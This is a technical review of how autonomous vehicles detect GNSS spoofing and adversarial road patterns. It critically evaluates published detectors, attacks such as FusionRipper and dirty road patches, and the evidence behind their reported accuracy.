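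A detector that learns from demonstration can still depend on attack data. Ying and colleagues describe an earlier version, from Yang's 2022 doctoral dissertation, that passed its results to a decision tree trained on both normal and attacked tracks. They turned to one-class classification because that version could detect only known attacks.

### Measuring the residual

Onboard sensors can resolve the ambiguity of a lane change, because they register only a real one.

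The residual expresses any disagreement with GNSS as a distance. Over a short interval Δt, it is

residual = [GNSS position now − GNSS position Δt ago] − onboard movement

The onboard movement can come from the wheel speed v and the heading ψ:

onboard movement = (v × Δt × cos ψ, v × Δt × sin ψ)

The two numbers in brackets are the distances travelled east and north, and ψ is measured from east. If a car drives east at 15 metres a second, its sensors measure a movement of (1.5, 0) metres in a tenth of a second. If GNSS gives (1.5, 0.4) metres, the residual is (0, 0.4) metres, so GNSS shows a sideways movement that the car did not make.

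The residual does not reveal a false position while its offset from the true position stays constant. If a spoofer shifts the position five metres to the left and holds it there, the residual is five metres during the interval that contains the jump, then returns to zero because the false track moves exactly as the car does. A detector that misses the jump cannot detect the spoofing from the residual until the offset changes again.

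Comparing positions instead of movements avoids this problem, because the five-metre gap lasts as long as the attack. But the detector then needs a second source of position, which it can get by adding up the movements measured onboard. This works only for a short time, until the measurement errors build up.

### A second position from radio networks

Filippou, Achilleos and colleagues (2023), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting GPS Location Spoofing Attacks*, get the second position from mobile-phone masts, Wi-Fi transmitters and similar sources. Their detector uses the difference between the GPS position and this network position. To keep the two in agreement, an attacker would also have to falsify the network signals, which Filippou and colleagues consider much harder.

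They tested the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 20 readings a second. The training data was 35,428 normal readings from three journeys. The attacks shifted the GPS position by a constant 5, 6 or 9 metres in each coordinate.

The best of the four one-class methods was the local outlier factor. It compares the density of training samples around a new input with the density around that input's neighbours, and treats the input as abnormal if its own density is much lower. Each input consisted of the current reading and the ten before it. On the test journeys, the method had a recall of 99.31 percent and a false-positive rate of 2.44 percent. At 20 readings a second, that is a false alarm about every two seconds, so a car would need a further rule for deciding when to act on an alarm.

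Filippou and colleagues found that adding ten earlier readings to the current one raised the local outlier factor's G-mean from 79 to 98 percent on the data they used for tuning. The G-mean is the square root of the product of recall and the share of normal samples that pass. Averaging several readings reduces random errors but leaves a constant offset intact. Beyond a certain length, longer windows made detection worse because they mixed normal and attacked readings whenever an attack began or ended.

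With the ten-reading window, an autoencoder scored lowest of the four models, at 94 percent, while an isolation forest and a one-class SVM scored within half a percentage point of the best. Each reading has only two numbers and the offset to detect is constant, so there is little structure for a deep network to learn.

Filippou and colleagues give the standard deviation of the noise as 3 metres for the GPS position and 10 metres for the network position, in each coordinate. The difference between the two positions should then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 10²), or 10.4 metres, in each coordinate. With that much noise, even a detector that knew the attack shifted each coordinate by 5 metres, and in which direction, could classify only about 63 percent of single readings correctly. Yet the isolation forest had a G-mean of 87 percent on single readings. The effective noise was probably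 well below the stated values, perhaps because a filter had smoothed the network positions, which Filippou and colleagues describe as an option. Their results therefore seem to apply only when the second position is much more accurate than the stated 10 metres.

They also compared the local outlier factor with a fixed limit on the average distance between the two positions. The fixed limit had a recall of 85.85 percent and a false-positive rate of 18.8 percent. It isn't clear how much of the gap between the two methods comes from learning, because the fixed limit used an average of five readings, half the window of the local outlier factor. The limit was also badly calibrated for the test journeys, since it was meant to allow only 5 percent false positives.

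The training data contained no attacked readings, but Filippou and colleagues chose the methods' settings using two journeys with labelled attacks, each a constant offset of 5 metres. The test attacks were of the same kind, but two of them used sizes that were not in the tuning data. The experiment shows that the detector can handle a larger constant offset than the one used for tuning, but it gives little evidence about other types of attack.

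### Thresholds from clean driving

*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* applies the residual to Honda Research Institute recordings of real driving in suburbs, on city streets and on highways around San Francisco. A neural network receives ten consecutive readings of speed and heading, and the time between readings, and predicts how far the car has moved. The detector compares this prediction with the movement that GPS reports. The speed and heading formula would give a similar prediction, but a trained network can also learn to correct constant errors, such as those caused by a slightly wrong wheel size.

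The alarm limits, the largest errors found in clean data, were 1.79 metres for movement and 2.91 metres a second for speed. The movement limit is very loose. At the stated rate of 100 readings a second, ten readings last a tenth of a second, so an error of 1.79 metres corresponds to a speed error of almost 18 metres a second. This limit may be the result of a few bad readings. The limit for speed errors is much tighter.

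The test used edited GPS coordinates, with 25 attacks of each type. Recall was 100 percent for false positions while the car was moving, with a false-positive rate of 1.38 percent. Recall was 98.9 percent for false movement while the car stood still and 99.16 percent for a position that froze while the car drove on, with no false positives in either case.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it appears. The attacks seem to have been added to the same clean recordings used to set the thresholds. If so, no unaltered reading could cause a false alarm, because the thresholds were the largest errors in those readings. A fair estimate of the false-alarm rate would need clean journeys that were not used to set the thresholds.

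The high recall is easier to accept, at least for the two attacks that contradict the car's state of motion. If the speedometer shows 50 kilometres an hour and GPS shows zero, the difference far exceeds any plausible sensor error. Comparing the two speeds also identifies the type of attack, which a single anomaly score can't do. The method's adaptive part is for small shifts that stay below these limits and add up over time.

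### Detecting the car's reaction

Han and colleagues' detector, T-GP, looks only for the jolt that appears in the car's motion data when the software steers by a false position.

Han and colleagues tested T-GP with Apollo 5.0 in the LGSVL driving simulator. They ran the attack towards the curb and the attack into the opposite lane ten times each. T-GP raised an alarm within six messages of the start of an attack, or about 0.07 seconds. A car moving at 54 kilometres an hour travels about a metre in that time. The other methods took longer to raise an alarm.

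The detector was trained and tested on little data. At 85 messages a second, the 32,115 normal messages used for training represent just over six minutes of driving. The 20 test runs contained 7,645 normal messages (about 90 seconds) and 396 attacked ones (less than five seconds), with 14 to 26 attacked messages in each run. Ninety seconds of normal driving is too short to establish how often the detector would raise a false alarm in an hour of traffic. Han and colleagues observed that the motion data look different under attack than during ordinary turns and lane changes, but they report no test with emergency braking or a swerve around an obstacle.

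The speed of the alarm is also hard to explain by the car's movement alone, because a real car's steering and body take time to respond and 0.07 seconds is very short for that. Some of the jump in the motion values may come directly from Apollo's fusion software, which supplies those values to T-GP. A detector connected to the raw sensors might therefore take longer to raise an alarm.

T-GP depends on a reaction, so it can detect only attacks that affect the motion data. If sensor fusion gives the false position very little weight, the car stays on course. That is harmless for the moment, but T-GP gives no warning of the attack. A residual could reveal the same attack before it affected the steering.

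Han and colleagues plotted precision, recall and F1 for each method without printing the values, but they published statistical tests of the differences in F1. T-GP had a higher average F1 than the same network with an L2 penalty, the ordinary penalty on large weights, but the difference was not statistically significant. The p-values were 0.13 for the attacks towards the curb and 0.25 for those into the opposite lane. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

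These results don't prove that the two penalties work equally well, because a test with ten runs per attack can easily miss a modest improvement. The test also treated the two sets of scores as independent, although both methods were evaluated on the same ten runs. A test that compared them run by run might have been more sensitive.

T-GP beat the one-class SVM, the isolation forest, HRN and Deep SVDD at the 0.05 level on both attacks. The margin over Deep SVDD was the least certain, with a p-value of 0.049 for attacks into the opposite lane. This version of Deep SVDD extracted features with the same transformer encoder as T-GP, so the encoder cannot explain all of T-GP's advantage. The training objective probably matters too, even if the choice between the two penalties does not.

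### What labelled attacks add

Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues (2024), in *GPS-IDS*, call their detector anomaly-based, but it learns from labelled examples of both normal driving and attacks. The study's main strength is its data, because the team broadcast counterfeit signals instead of editing recorded coordinates. They built a 2.5-kilogram rover on a one-tenth-scale model truck chassis and drove it at about 1 metre a second. They attacked it in open fields in Tucson, Arizona, and kept the counterfeit signal's range below 3 metres to protect other receivers.

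The rover completed 180 rounds of normal driving and 65 rounds under attack. It recorded 44 quantities once a second, and the detector used 14 of them, including the rover's position, the number of satellites, the steering angle and the distance from the planned path. The attacks used real signals, which had side effects that edited coordinates lack. For example, the rover lost its lock on the satellites during an attack, and a detector can use that as evidence.

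These attacks were obvious. In the round that Abrar and colleagues plotted, the rover moved at walking pace, but its recorded speed rose to 80 metres a second and its recorded position was more than 740 metres from the planned path. They also simulated attacks in CARLA by replacing each position with a random one, spread about as widely as the vehicle's whole route. An attacker who wants to move a car half a lane would cause much smaller changes in the data.

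The best of seven classifiers, a small neural network, had an average F1 of 94.4 percent on the real recordings, and the same type of network reached 97.1 percent in simulation. In a recording that captured the start of an attack, the classifier raised an alarm after 10 seconds, while the rover's built-in sensor-fusion check took 23 seconds. Abrar and colleagues note that the counterfeit signal needed about 4 to 7 seconds to take effect. Even so, a car at 54 kilometres an hour would travel 150 metres in 10 seconds.

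The labels helped much less when the location changed. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learned from recordings in a park. It caught 99.6 percent of attacked samples from the same park but only 57.6 percent of those from the university campus. A support vector classifier fell from 99.5 to 5.8 percent, and the neural network from 98.5 to 86.1 percent. The scores from the same park are also inflated because Abrar and colleagues divided the recordings at random, so neighbouring seconds of one run could appear in both the training and test data.

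In the work-in-progress paper *Modeling and Detecting Falsified Vehicle Trajectories Under Data Spoofing Attacks*, Ying, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on labelled examples of two simulated attacks. One makes a car appear to slow down for no reason, which misleads a traffic signal about when the car will arrive. The other makes the car appear to drift out of its lane. The classifiers were 97.70 percent accurate on these two attacks and 100 percent accurate on several others they had not been trained on.

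The higher score on unfamiliar attacks suggests that those attacks were easier to detect. Ying and colleagues had designed the two training attacks to be consistent with the vehicle's physics and, for the false slowdown, with the surrounding traffic. A classifier trained on subtle attacks may well recognise cruder ones, but the result doesn't show that it would recognise an equally subtle new attack. Two of their classifiers use only the average speed and the variation in the rate of turn. Those two measures may be enough on one simulated stretch of highway with a single set of traffic lights, but probably not across a whole city.

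Designers can use labels to learn which departures from normal matter and where to put the threshold. Filippou and colleagues used some of this information when they tuned their settings, and so did the designers of the roundabout detector when they selected its five measurements. These detectors therefore differ from GPS-IDS in degree. Attacks shape the model itself in GPS-IDS, while in the other two they influence only the choice of settings or measurements.

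### Labels for manoeuvres instead of attacks

Aldeen and colleagues use labels for the driving but none for attacks. Their detector uses a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text together. For each four-second window, the model receives up to twelve camera frames and a sentence describing how the speed, forward acceleration and rate of turn have changed. It then classifies the car as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopped. A separate calculation derives the manoeuvre from the GNSS track, and the detector raises an alarm if the two results keep disagreeing.

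This is a coarse form of the residual that compares manoeuvres instead of distances in metres. It can detect an attack that was absent from the training data, provided the attack changes the apparent manoeuvre. The detector also names the two conflicting manoeuvres, which explains the alarm.

Without further training, two existing models named the manoeuvre correctly in only 23 and 32 percent of cases. Aldeen and colleagues then trained them further (fine-tuned them) for this task on 820 short clips of attack-free driving in Tokyo. On the team's own recordings from Tuscaloosa, the fine-tuned models reached F1 scores of 94 and 95 percent. These scores measure how well the models recognise manoeuvres, not how well they detect attacks.

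In the attack tests, both models caught all 10 wrong turns and all 20 windows in which a stationary car appeared to move. When the position froze while the car drove on, one model caught 56 of 60 windows (93 percent) and the other caught 53 (88 percent). These numbers are small, so the true detection rates are quite uncertain. A detector that catches three in four wrong turns would still catch ten in a row about once in 18 attempts. The windows also overlap, so 20 windows may come from far fewer than 20 separate stops. Aldeen and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for unaltered journeys. A model that misnames about one manoeuvre in 20 could cause many false alarms unless the rule for persistent disagreement removes them.

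The language model's contribution is doubtful. For frozen positions and false movement, the system compares the GNSS speed with the wheel speed and queries the model only if the two keep differing. By then the wheel sensor has already revealed the mismatch. In most of the missed windows, the model classified a moving car as stopped, so the confirmation step could suppress a correct alarm.

The camera may help more with turns. When Aldeen and colleagues removed the images, overall accuracy fell from 95 percent to between 82 and 86 percent. But they had also trained a small network on the motion sensors alone, to choose which sensors to include, and it recognised the same four manoeuvres with an F1 of 96 percent. The two results may come from different test data, but they suggest that a much simpler model could recognise these manoeuvres most of the time.

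The simpler model would also be easier to run in a car. Each call to the vision-language model took about half a second on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, and used 14 to 16 gigabytes of memory. Aldeen and colleagues reduced the number of calls by 86 percent by skipping windows in which the speed and rate of turn barely changed. This lowers the average computing load but doesn't make the remaining calls any faster.

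## Positions that drift away slowly

A sudden five-metre jump in position is easy to detect from the residual. If a spoofer spreads the same shift over many steps, each step adds only a few centimetres to the residual, which stays within its normal range. Wang, Hong and Ban (2022), in *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction*, call this a gradual drift or stealthy attack.

Suppose the sideways residual in normal driving averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres per step, and there are ten steps a second. The false position drifts 0.05 metres to the left at each step. That is half a standard deviation, so a threshold that flags 1 percent of normal steps flags only about 2 percent of attacked ones. After 40 steps, or four seconds, the reported position is 2 metres off, enough to take a car out of its lane.

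The sum of the residuals is more informative than any single one, because random errors partly cancel. If the errors in different steps are independent, the sum of 40 residuals has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √40, or 0.63 metres. The accumulated drift of 2 metres is about 3.2 standard deviations from zero. In normal driving, about one in 630 stretches of 40 steps would produce a sum that large.

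### How a false position can take over sensor fusion

Sensor fusion should stop such a drift, since lidar readings keep pulling the estimate back towards the true position. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested this on the fusion software in Baidu's Apollo, which uses a Kalman filter to weight each reading according to its uncertainty. A chi-squared test in the filter rejects or limits any reading that is further from the current estimate than the uncertainty in both can explain.

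Fusion usually limited the effect of false satellite positions. Shen and colleagues searched ten-second windows of a recorded drive in Sunnyvale, California, for the most damaging sequence of false positions. In 71 percent of the windows, even the worst sequence moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, the largest error was under 8 centimetres. But in 14 percent of the windows from the real drive, the error grew exponentially and passed two metres.

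A simplified example shows how both outcomes are possible. Suppose the filter rejects any reading more than a metre from its estimate. When lidar is working well, GNSS might get a weight of 0.05 and lidar a weight of 0.5. A false reading one metre to the left of the estimate moves it 5 centimetres, and the next lidar reading halves the error. However often this repeats, the error never exceeds 10 centimetres.

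Now suppose lidar matching is poor, so that GNSS gets a weight of 0.5 and lidar only 0.1. The first false reading moves the estimate by 50 centimetres, and lidar brings it back to 45. A second false reading, a metre from the new estimate, raises the error to 95 centimetres, and lidar reduces it to about 86. After the third, the error is about 1.36 metres. The correct lidar reading is now more than a metre from the estimate, so the filter rejects it, leaving no other position reading to counter the false GNSS one.

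Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. They linked it to periods when ordinary sensor noise and matching errors make both the filter's estimate and the lidar position relatively uncertain. An attacker in a following car can't observe that uncertainty directly, so their attack, FusionRipper, holds a small offset until the victim visibly strays from the lane centre, then increases the offset exponentially.

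FusionRipper was tested on six recordings of real driving, with up to two minutes for each attack. On every recording, it shifted the car's estimated position far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts, and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3 percent. The attack took less than 35 seconds on average.

Shen and colleagues got those rates by trying many combinations of attack settings and using the best for each recording. When they chose the settings using other recordings, the average success rates were 84.2 and 80.7 percent. They attacked recordings and a simulated car, not a real one. Apollo's was the only production-grade fusion software they could obtain, so the results don't establish how vulnerable other companies' cars were. They contacted 29 companies that were developing or testing automated vehicles. According to their account in Synced (2021),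 17 had started to investigate and one was working on a fix.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation Against GPS Spoofing Attack*, designed another such attack that passes the chi-squared test and drives the car off the road. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost Navigator*, examine how the victim's own motion affects spoofing of fused positions, which they argue earlier studies had overlooked. Their scenarios include fast cruising on a straight road, pulling away from a standstill and accelerating out of a turn. If some of these movements make fusion more vulnerable, an attacker driving behind the car can time an attack more easily by watching it turn or accelerate.

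### Adding up small mismatches

A detector that sums residuals has to decide where to start, because it doesn't know when an attack began. The cumulative-sum rule solves this with a running total, S, which it updates at every step:

S = max(0, S + evidence − tolerance)

The evidence can be the residual in one direction or its squared size. The detector subtracts a fixed tolerance at each update and raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. Because S can't fall below zero, an hour of normal driving doesn't build up a negative total that evidence of a later attack would first have to offset.

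In the drift example, the evidence is the residual to the left and the tolerance is 0.025 metres. In normal driving, S tends to fall by 0.025 metres a step, so it stays near zero. During the attack, it rises by 0.025 metres a step on average. With a threshold of 1 metre, the alarm comes after about 37 steps, when the reported position is about 1.8 metres off. Random errors alone would cause a false alarm roughly every three and a half minutes. A threshold of 1.5 metres raises that interval to about 43 minutes, but the alarm comes after about 57 steps, when the position is 2.8 metres off.

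These figures assume that normal errors average out to zero, but some errors in the onboard sensors always point the same way. At 15 metres a second, a car covers 1.5 metres in each step. If its measured heading is wrong by two degrees, its measured sideways movement is off by 1.5 × sin 2°, or 0.052 metres, at every step, which is slightly more than the drift in the attack. Without a tolerance, even a much smaller heading error would eventually raise an alarm on an ordinary journey.

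The tolerance therefore has to exceed the steady error of a car that is working normally. At this speed, a tolerance of 0.025 metres per step allows for a heading error of just under one degree. But it also misses an equally slow false drift, so an attacker who knows the tolerance can avoid detection by staying below it.

The evidence must also come from a reference that the attack hasn't already changed. Wang and colleagues simulated a cumulative-sum detector that compared GPS with the position predicted by the car's Kalman filter. The detector caught 86 percent of the false readings when the false position had a constant offset of four metres, but only 22 percent when the offset started at about a metre and grew to roughly four over 20 seconds. They attribute this weakness to small early errors that enter the filter and cause its predictions to follow the false track.

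### A neural network with a running total

Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, a study from September 2026, feed a cumulative sum into a neural network. They first divide the residual by its normal spread and square it, as in the score worked out by hand earlier. They then subtract the median value from normal driving and a tolerance, which leaves the excess. The running total is

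total = max(0, ρ × previous total + excess)

where ρ is at most 1, and any lower value makes old evidence fade. The network also receives the current residual, its rate of change and the change in that rate. It is a "liquid" network, which means that the speed at which its memory responds depends on the input. It estimates the probability of spoofing at each step, and the detector raises an alarm after eight consecutive estimates of at least 0.6.

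Sabir and colleagues trained the network on labelled examples of normal driving and attacks, and used more labelled data to choose the alarm settings, so this is not a one-class detector. Only the residual's baseline (its median and normal spread) came from normal data alone.

They tested the detector on AV-GPS, the rover recordings released with GPS-IDS. On held-out recordings from the main set, it had an AUC of 0.9932, a recall of 0.848 and a false-positive rate of 0.27 percent. When they retrained it without the running total, recall fell to 0.12 and the detector missed half of the attacks entirely. When they removed the rates of change instead, recall rose to 0.985, but the false-positive rate reached 33 percent.

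The running total clearly matters to this detector, but AV-GPS is a poor test of slow drift because it includes at least one very large jump in position. After such a jump, the total can keep the alarm on even when the residual has returned to nearly zero. Part of the fall in recall to 0.12 without the total may therefore come from the alarm switching off too early after a jump, rather than from an inability to add up weak evidence.

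It is also unclear how much the liquid network contributes. With the same inputs, XGBoost, a standard method that combines decision trees, had a recall of 0.881 and a slightly higher F1 than the liquid network, but its mean detection delay was 14.5 seconds, against 3.5 for the network. Much of the detector's accuracy probably comes from the inputs Sabir and colleagues designed, which a simpler model could also use.

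The learned detector and the rover's built-in detector, which uses a Kalman filter, both found the two attacks in a separate sequence of 636 samples. The Kalman-filter detector had a mean delay of 25.5 seconds and no false alarms. The learned detector had a mean delay of 35.0 seconds and raised false alarms in two episodes, covering 29 samples in total. The learned detector was faster on the first attack but slower on the second. Two attacks are too few to rank the detectors, but these results give no reason to replace the simpler Kalman-filter detector.

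At another location, the learned detector flagged 95 percent of the attacked samples but confirmed no alarm for one of the four attacks. Recall per sample can mislead because a few long attacks can supply most of the samples, so a detector can miss a short attack completely and still have high recall.

An August 2026 variant by Sabir and colleagues also trains on attack labels, but it examines ten steps at a time and keeps no memory between windows. Its F1 was 95.35 percent on the main test and 97.77 percent on the sequence with two attacks. It responded within four steps of the start of each of those two attacks, which suggests that neither was very gradual. At the other location, it flagged 12.6 percent of normal samples.

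### Checking against the roadside and the lane

The error in an independent measurement of position doesn't grow with the length of the journey, unlike the error in a position calculated by adding up motion-sensor readings.

Wang and colleagues propose getting that measurement from roadside units, which are radio transmitters at known locations. A car uses the received signal to estimate its distance from a unit, then combines several such distances with its own movement to calculate its position. Between units, it uses its IMU to track its movement from the last position calculated this way. Wang and colleagues assume that encryption protects the messages from the units.

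The detector is an isolation forest trained on driving without spoofing. Its inputs include the gap between the GPS position and the roadside position, and the uncertainty of that gap. It had a recall of 84 percent against the growing offset that defeated the cumulative-sum detector. A second test used simulated sensor readings along the real tracks of 15 vehicles. The isolation forest caught 67 percent of the false readings, while the cumulative-sum detector caught 14 percent.

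Adding roadside data mattered more than the choice of model. In the first test, a one-class SVM caught 57 percent of the false readings without roadside data and 86 percent with it. False alarms remained a problem, since about a quarter of the isolation forest's alarms in that test were false. Wang and colleagues used a setting that treats a fifth of the training samples as anomalous, although none came from an attack. They chose it because it balanced missed attacks and false alarms well in their tests.

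Inertial error returns wherever the roadside signal is missing. Each unit had a range of 500 metres, so units 1,000 metres apart covered the whole road, and recall was 83 percent. At a spacing of 2,000 metres, half the road had no coverage and recall fell to 65 percent. Covering a whole road network would therefore require many units.

Lane markings provide a reference without new roadside equipment. A camera measures the car's distance from the markings, and the detector computes the same distance from the reported position and a detailed map. The difference between the two is a residual in position rather than movement.

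Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, built a one-class detector on this residual. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one reading to the next, to predict the residual during normal driving, and used the average squared error of its predictions as the anomaly score. Against a gradually growing offset, the LSTM had a recall of 90 percent and a delay of 0.6 seconds, compared with 87 percent and 0.8 seconds for an isolation forest and 85 percent and 0.9 seconds for a cumulative sum.

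The LSTM had a clearer advantage over the cumulative sum in false alarms, with a precision of 98 percent against 73 percent. But if the recent residuals fed to the network are already drifting, it may predict further drift, which would keep the error small, and the drift could go undetected. The offsets in this test grew exponentially, which makes them harder to predict than a slow, steady drift.

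*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) applies the cumulative-sum rule to a similar residual, using the fused position instead of raw GPS. In normal driving, the camera and the fused position always agreed to within 0.6 metres. The paper sets the tolerance to 0.6 metres and the threshold to 0.1, so a single mismatch above 0.7 metres triggers an alarm. The rule hardly needs to accumulate evidence, because the mismatch already contains the accumulated drift.

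One detector caught all 562 FusionRipper attacks in the test without false alarms. Another, which predicted the car's position from a model of its motion, did only slightly better than chance. On one winding route, its predictions were off by more than a metre on average after one second.

The perfect score is limited evidence because Shen and colleagues chose the tolerance and threshold on the test recordings, and the 562 attacks are different starting points in only four drives. Their method of adding attacks to the recordings also appears to exaggerate the mismatch. It moves the fused position to one side and the car to the other by the same amount, so the gap is twice the position error. If the car kept steering its estimated position back to the lane centre, the gap would equal the error. In simulations where Apollo steered the car, the detector still caught the attack in all 40 runs,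 with no false alarms in normal driving.

After an alarm, the car is still in danger until it stops, which took about seven seconds on average in the highway recordings. When the simulated response braked but kept steering by the fused position, more than three-quarters of the attacks on one highway still succeeded. Shen and colleagues instead combined the lane and fused positions during braking, giving less weight to whichever showed the larger deviation from the lane centre. Every car then stopped inside its lane, although four crossed a lane line while braking.

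A lane check measures only sideways position, so it can't detect a false position that drifts along the road. It also doesn't work at junctions or where markings are missing, though only 0.8 percent of the attacks that Shen and colleagues analysed reached their goal there. The check also relies on the camera's lane detector, which a pattern on the road can mislead. Shen and colleagues assume that no attacker targets the lane detector and the satellite position at the same time.

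## Recognising adversarial patterns on the road surface

A one-class detector trained on images of ordinary roads could flag patterns that may be misleading a car's lane detector. This works only if adversarial patterns look less like a road than everyday stains, repairs and shadows do.

### How a dirty road patch steers a car

The dirty road patch is a printed surface, laid in the lane, that looks like a stained road repair. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, designed it to mislead automated lane centring, a driver-assistance function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. The software uses a neural network to detect the lane lines, fits a curve to each and steers midway between them. The stains change the network's output so that the curves bend to one side, and the car follows them.

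A single misleading image has almost no effect. In the cars that Sato and colleagues modelled, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, or 1.25 degrees before the next camera image arrived. At 72 kilometres an hour, that moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore has to make the lane appear to bend in one image after another, even as the car's drift changes the camera's view of the patch. Sato and colleagues simulated this drift while adjusting the pattern by computer. They assumed the attacker knows the lane-centring software in full and has already recorded the target road.

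Because an attack must sustain its effect to succeed, a detector doesn't have to recognise the patch in the first image. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average, or 18 images at 20 images a second. But successive images of the same patch look very similar, so a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again.

To keep the patch inconspicuous, Sato and colleagues set four limits on its design. The stains could only brighten an asphalt-coloured background, without adding colour. They had to stay darker than the lane lines. They could cover only part of the patch, half of it in the main tests. Wherever the patch covered a real lane line, it had to show the same line in the same place.

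The patch was large (5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long), but its stains were faint. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the patch differed from the original road by 0.02 to 0.07 on average and by about 0.2 at most. Sato and colleagues point out that even the most visible version changed the road less than some real stains do.

They also asked 100 people whether they would take over from the software when they saw the patch. Even with the most visible version, fewer than 25 percent would have done so before the attack took effect. With the two fainter versions, fewer than 15 percent would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded, about the same as for a clean repair patch.

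### The measured effect on the car

Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard. To get there from the centre of the lane, the car has to shift 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. They attacked OpenPilot, an open-source lane-centring system that owners can install in many ordinary cars. They tried to steer the car left and right in each of 40 recorded drives. Between 97.5 and 100 percent of these 80 attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the stains were.

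The patches in these recordings were digital, so Sato and colleagues tested the physical steps separately. They printed a road and a patch on paper at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. With the patch, the software output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees expected from the design. Without it, the angle was 0.9 degrees to the right. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions, ranging in brightness from sunrise to an overcast midday.

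In the last step, a real Toyota Camry drove at about 45 kilometres an hour with the false lane output fed directly into its software and no patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all 10 attempts, and in none of 10 drives without the attack. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detector. The collision warning sounded in five of the 10 attempts, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never engaged.

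No single test combined a full-sized printed patch, a real road and a moving car. The separate results make such an attack plausible but don't establish how often it would succeed.

### Lines that look like lane markings

An attacker can also mislead a lane detector with a false lane line. In 2019, researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent used white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane on an unmarked road. On a marked road, the detector can also follow the real lines. When Sato and colleagues tried this attack against OpenPilot, the best solid white line they found succeeded in 2.5 percent of cases on a 12-metre stretch and 54 percent on a 36-metre stretch. The dirty patch succeeded in 66 percent of cases at the shorter length and 100 percent at the longer one.

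Other lane detectors are more vulnerable to false lines. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) compared four detectors of different designs in simulated drives based on 20 highway recordings. A drawn line took the car out of its lane in the direction the attacker intended in 30 to 90 percent of cases. Against two of the four detectors, the line worked better than a dirty patch designed with full knowledge of the network.

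The most vulnerable detector, LaneATT, represents each lane line as a straight line with sideways corrections. Sato and Chen suggest this may make it sensitive to any straight line on the road. The least vulnerable, PolyLaneNet, is biased towards straight lanes, which probably helped it because highways are mostly straight.

A drawn line is especially difficult for a one-class detector because the line itself can look normal. White stripes on asphalt appear in almost every normal road image. Only the stripe's position or direction is wrong, for example if it crosses the lane at a shallow angle, and the detector can recognise this only by comparing the stripe with the other markings. Even then, genuine lines also cut across lanes at exits, merges and roadworks.

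### Scoring a road image in tiles

Han and colleagues used T-GP, the same one-class detector they applied to satellite spoofing, to look for unusual patches in road images. They trained it on 3,268 normal images from the TuSimple collection, which shows US highways in daytime. They tested it on 358 other normal images and on copies of those images with an adversarial patch added. The comparison is sound because the road, weather and traffic are identical in each pair.

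T-GP scored 100 tiles in each image, each 32 by 32 pixels, and was trained on 326,800 tiles. A single flagged tile was enough to flag the image.

The patches followed an attack method from *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021). They were pasted in digitally, and such patches can have sharper edges and stronger contrast than a printed one filmed by a moving camera through dust and glare. Han and colleagues also mention no limits on colour or brightness like those on the dirty road patch. Both differences probably made the patches easier to detect.

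Han and colleagues treated every image that contained a patch as an attack, but they don't report whether the patches would have steered a car out of its lane. An error in a single image is a poor guide to whether a car would leave its lane. In Sato and Chen's study, LaneATT located lane lines most accurately in most single-image tests, yet it was the most vulnerable detector in simulated drives.

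T-GP had a higher average AUC than HRN and Deep SVDD, but its absolute performance seems weak. *ADS-Lead* reports 68.60 percent for a version of T-GP trained jointly by five simulated vehicles and tested on a mixture of fixed-size and distance-scaled patches. The paper calls this figure accuracy, although the corresponding results for traffic signs are AUC values. It also gives 68.60 percent as the starting value for images with artificial rain, which may be a mistake.

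If 68.60 percent is an AUC and the scores of normal and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch only about 5 percent of attacked images at a 1 percent false-positive rate, and about 28 percent at a 10 percent rate. If the figure is ordinary accuracy, the detector misclassified almost a third of the images.

### Why distance-scaled patches are harder to detect

Han and colleagues found that T-GP and every method they compared it with performed worse on patches scaled to their distance from the camera than on fixed-size patches. They suggest that some scaled patches were too small to recognise.

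The tile sizes could explain this. The fixed-size patch has the area of almost seven tiles, so it fills or nearly fills some of them. A patch a quarter as wide and a quarter as high covers less than half the area of one tile. If it lies where four tiles meet, it changes only about a tenth of each. The rest of each tile shows ordinary road, so the tile's anomaly score may hardly change.

A patch that lies flat on the road looks much smaller from farther away. At twice the distance, it looks half as wide and about a quarter as tall, so it covers about an eighth of the area in the image. The detector has the best chance of recognising the patch when the car is close to it, which leaves less time to respond. Tests that keep the patch the same size in the image at every distance remove this difficulty artificially, so results for patches scaled with distance are a better guide to performance on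 a real road.

A distant patch would fill more of a smaller tile. But each tile would show less of the surrounding road, and using more tiles would create more chances for false alarms.

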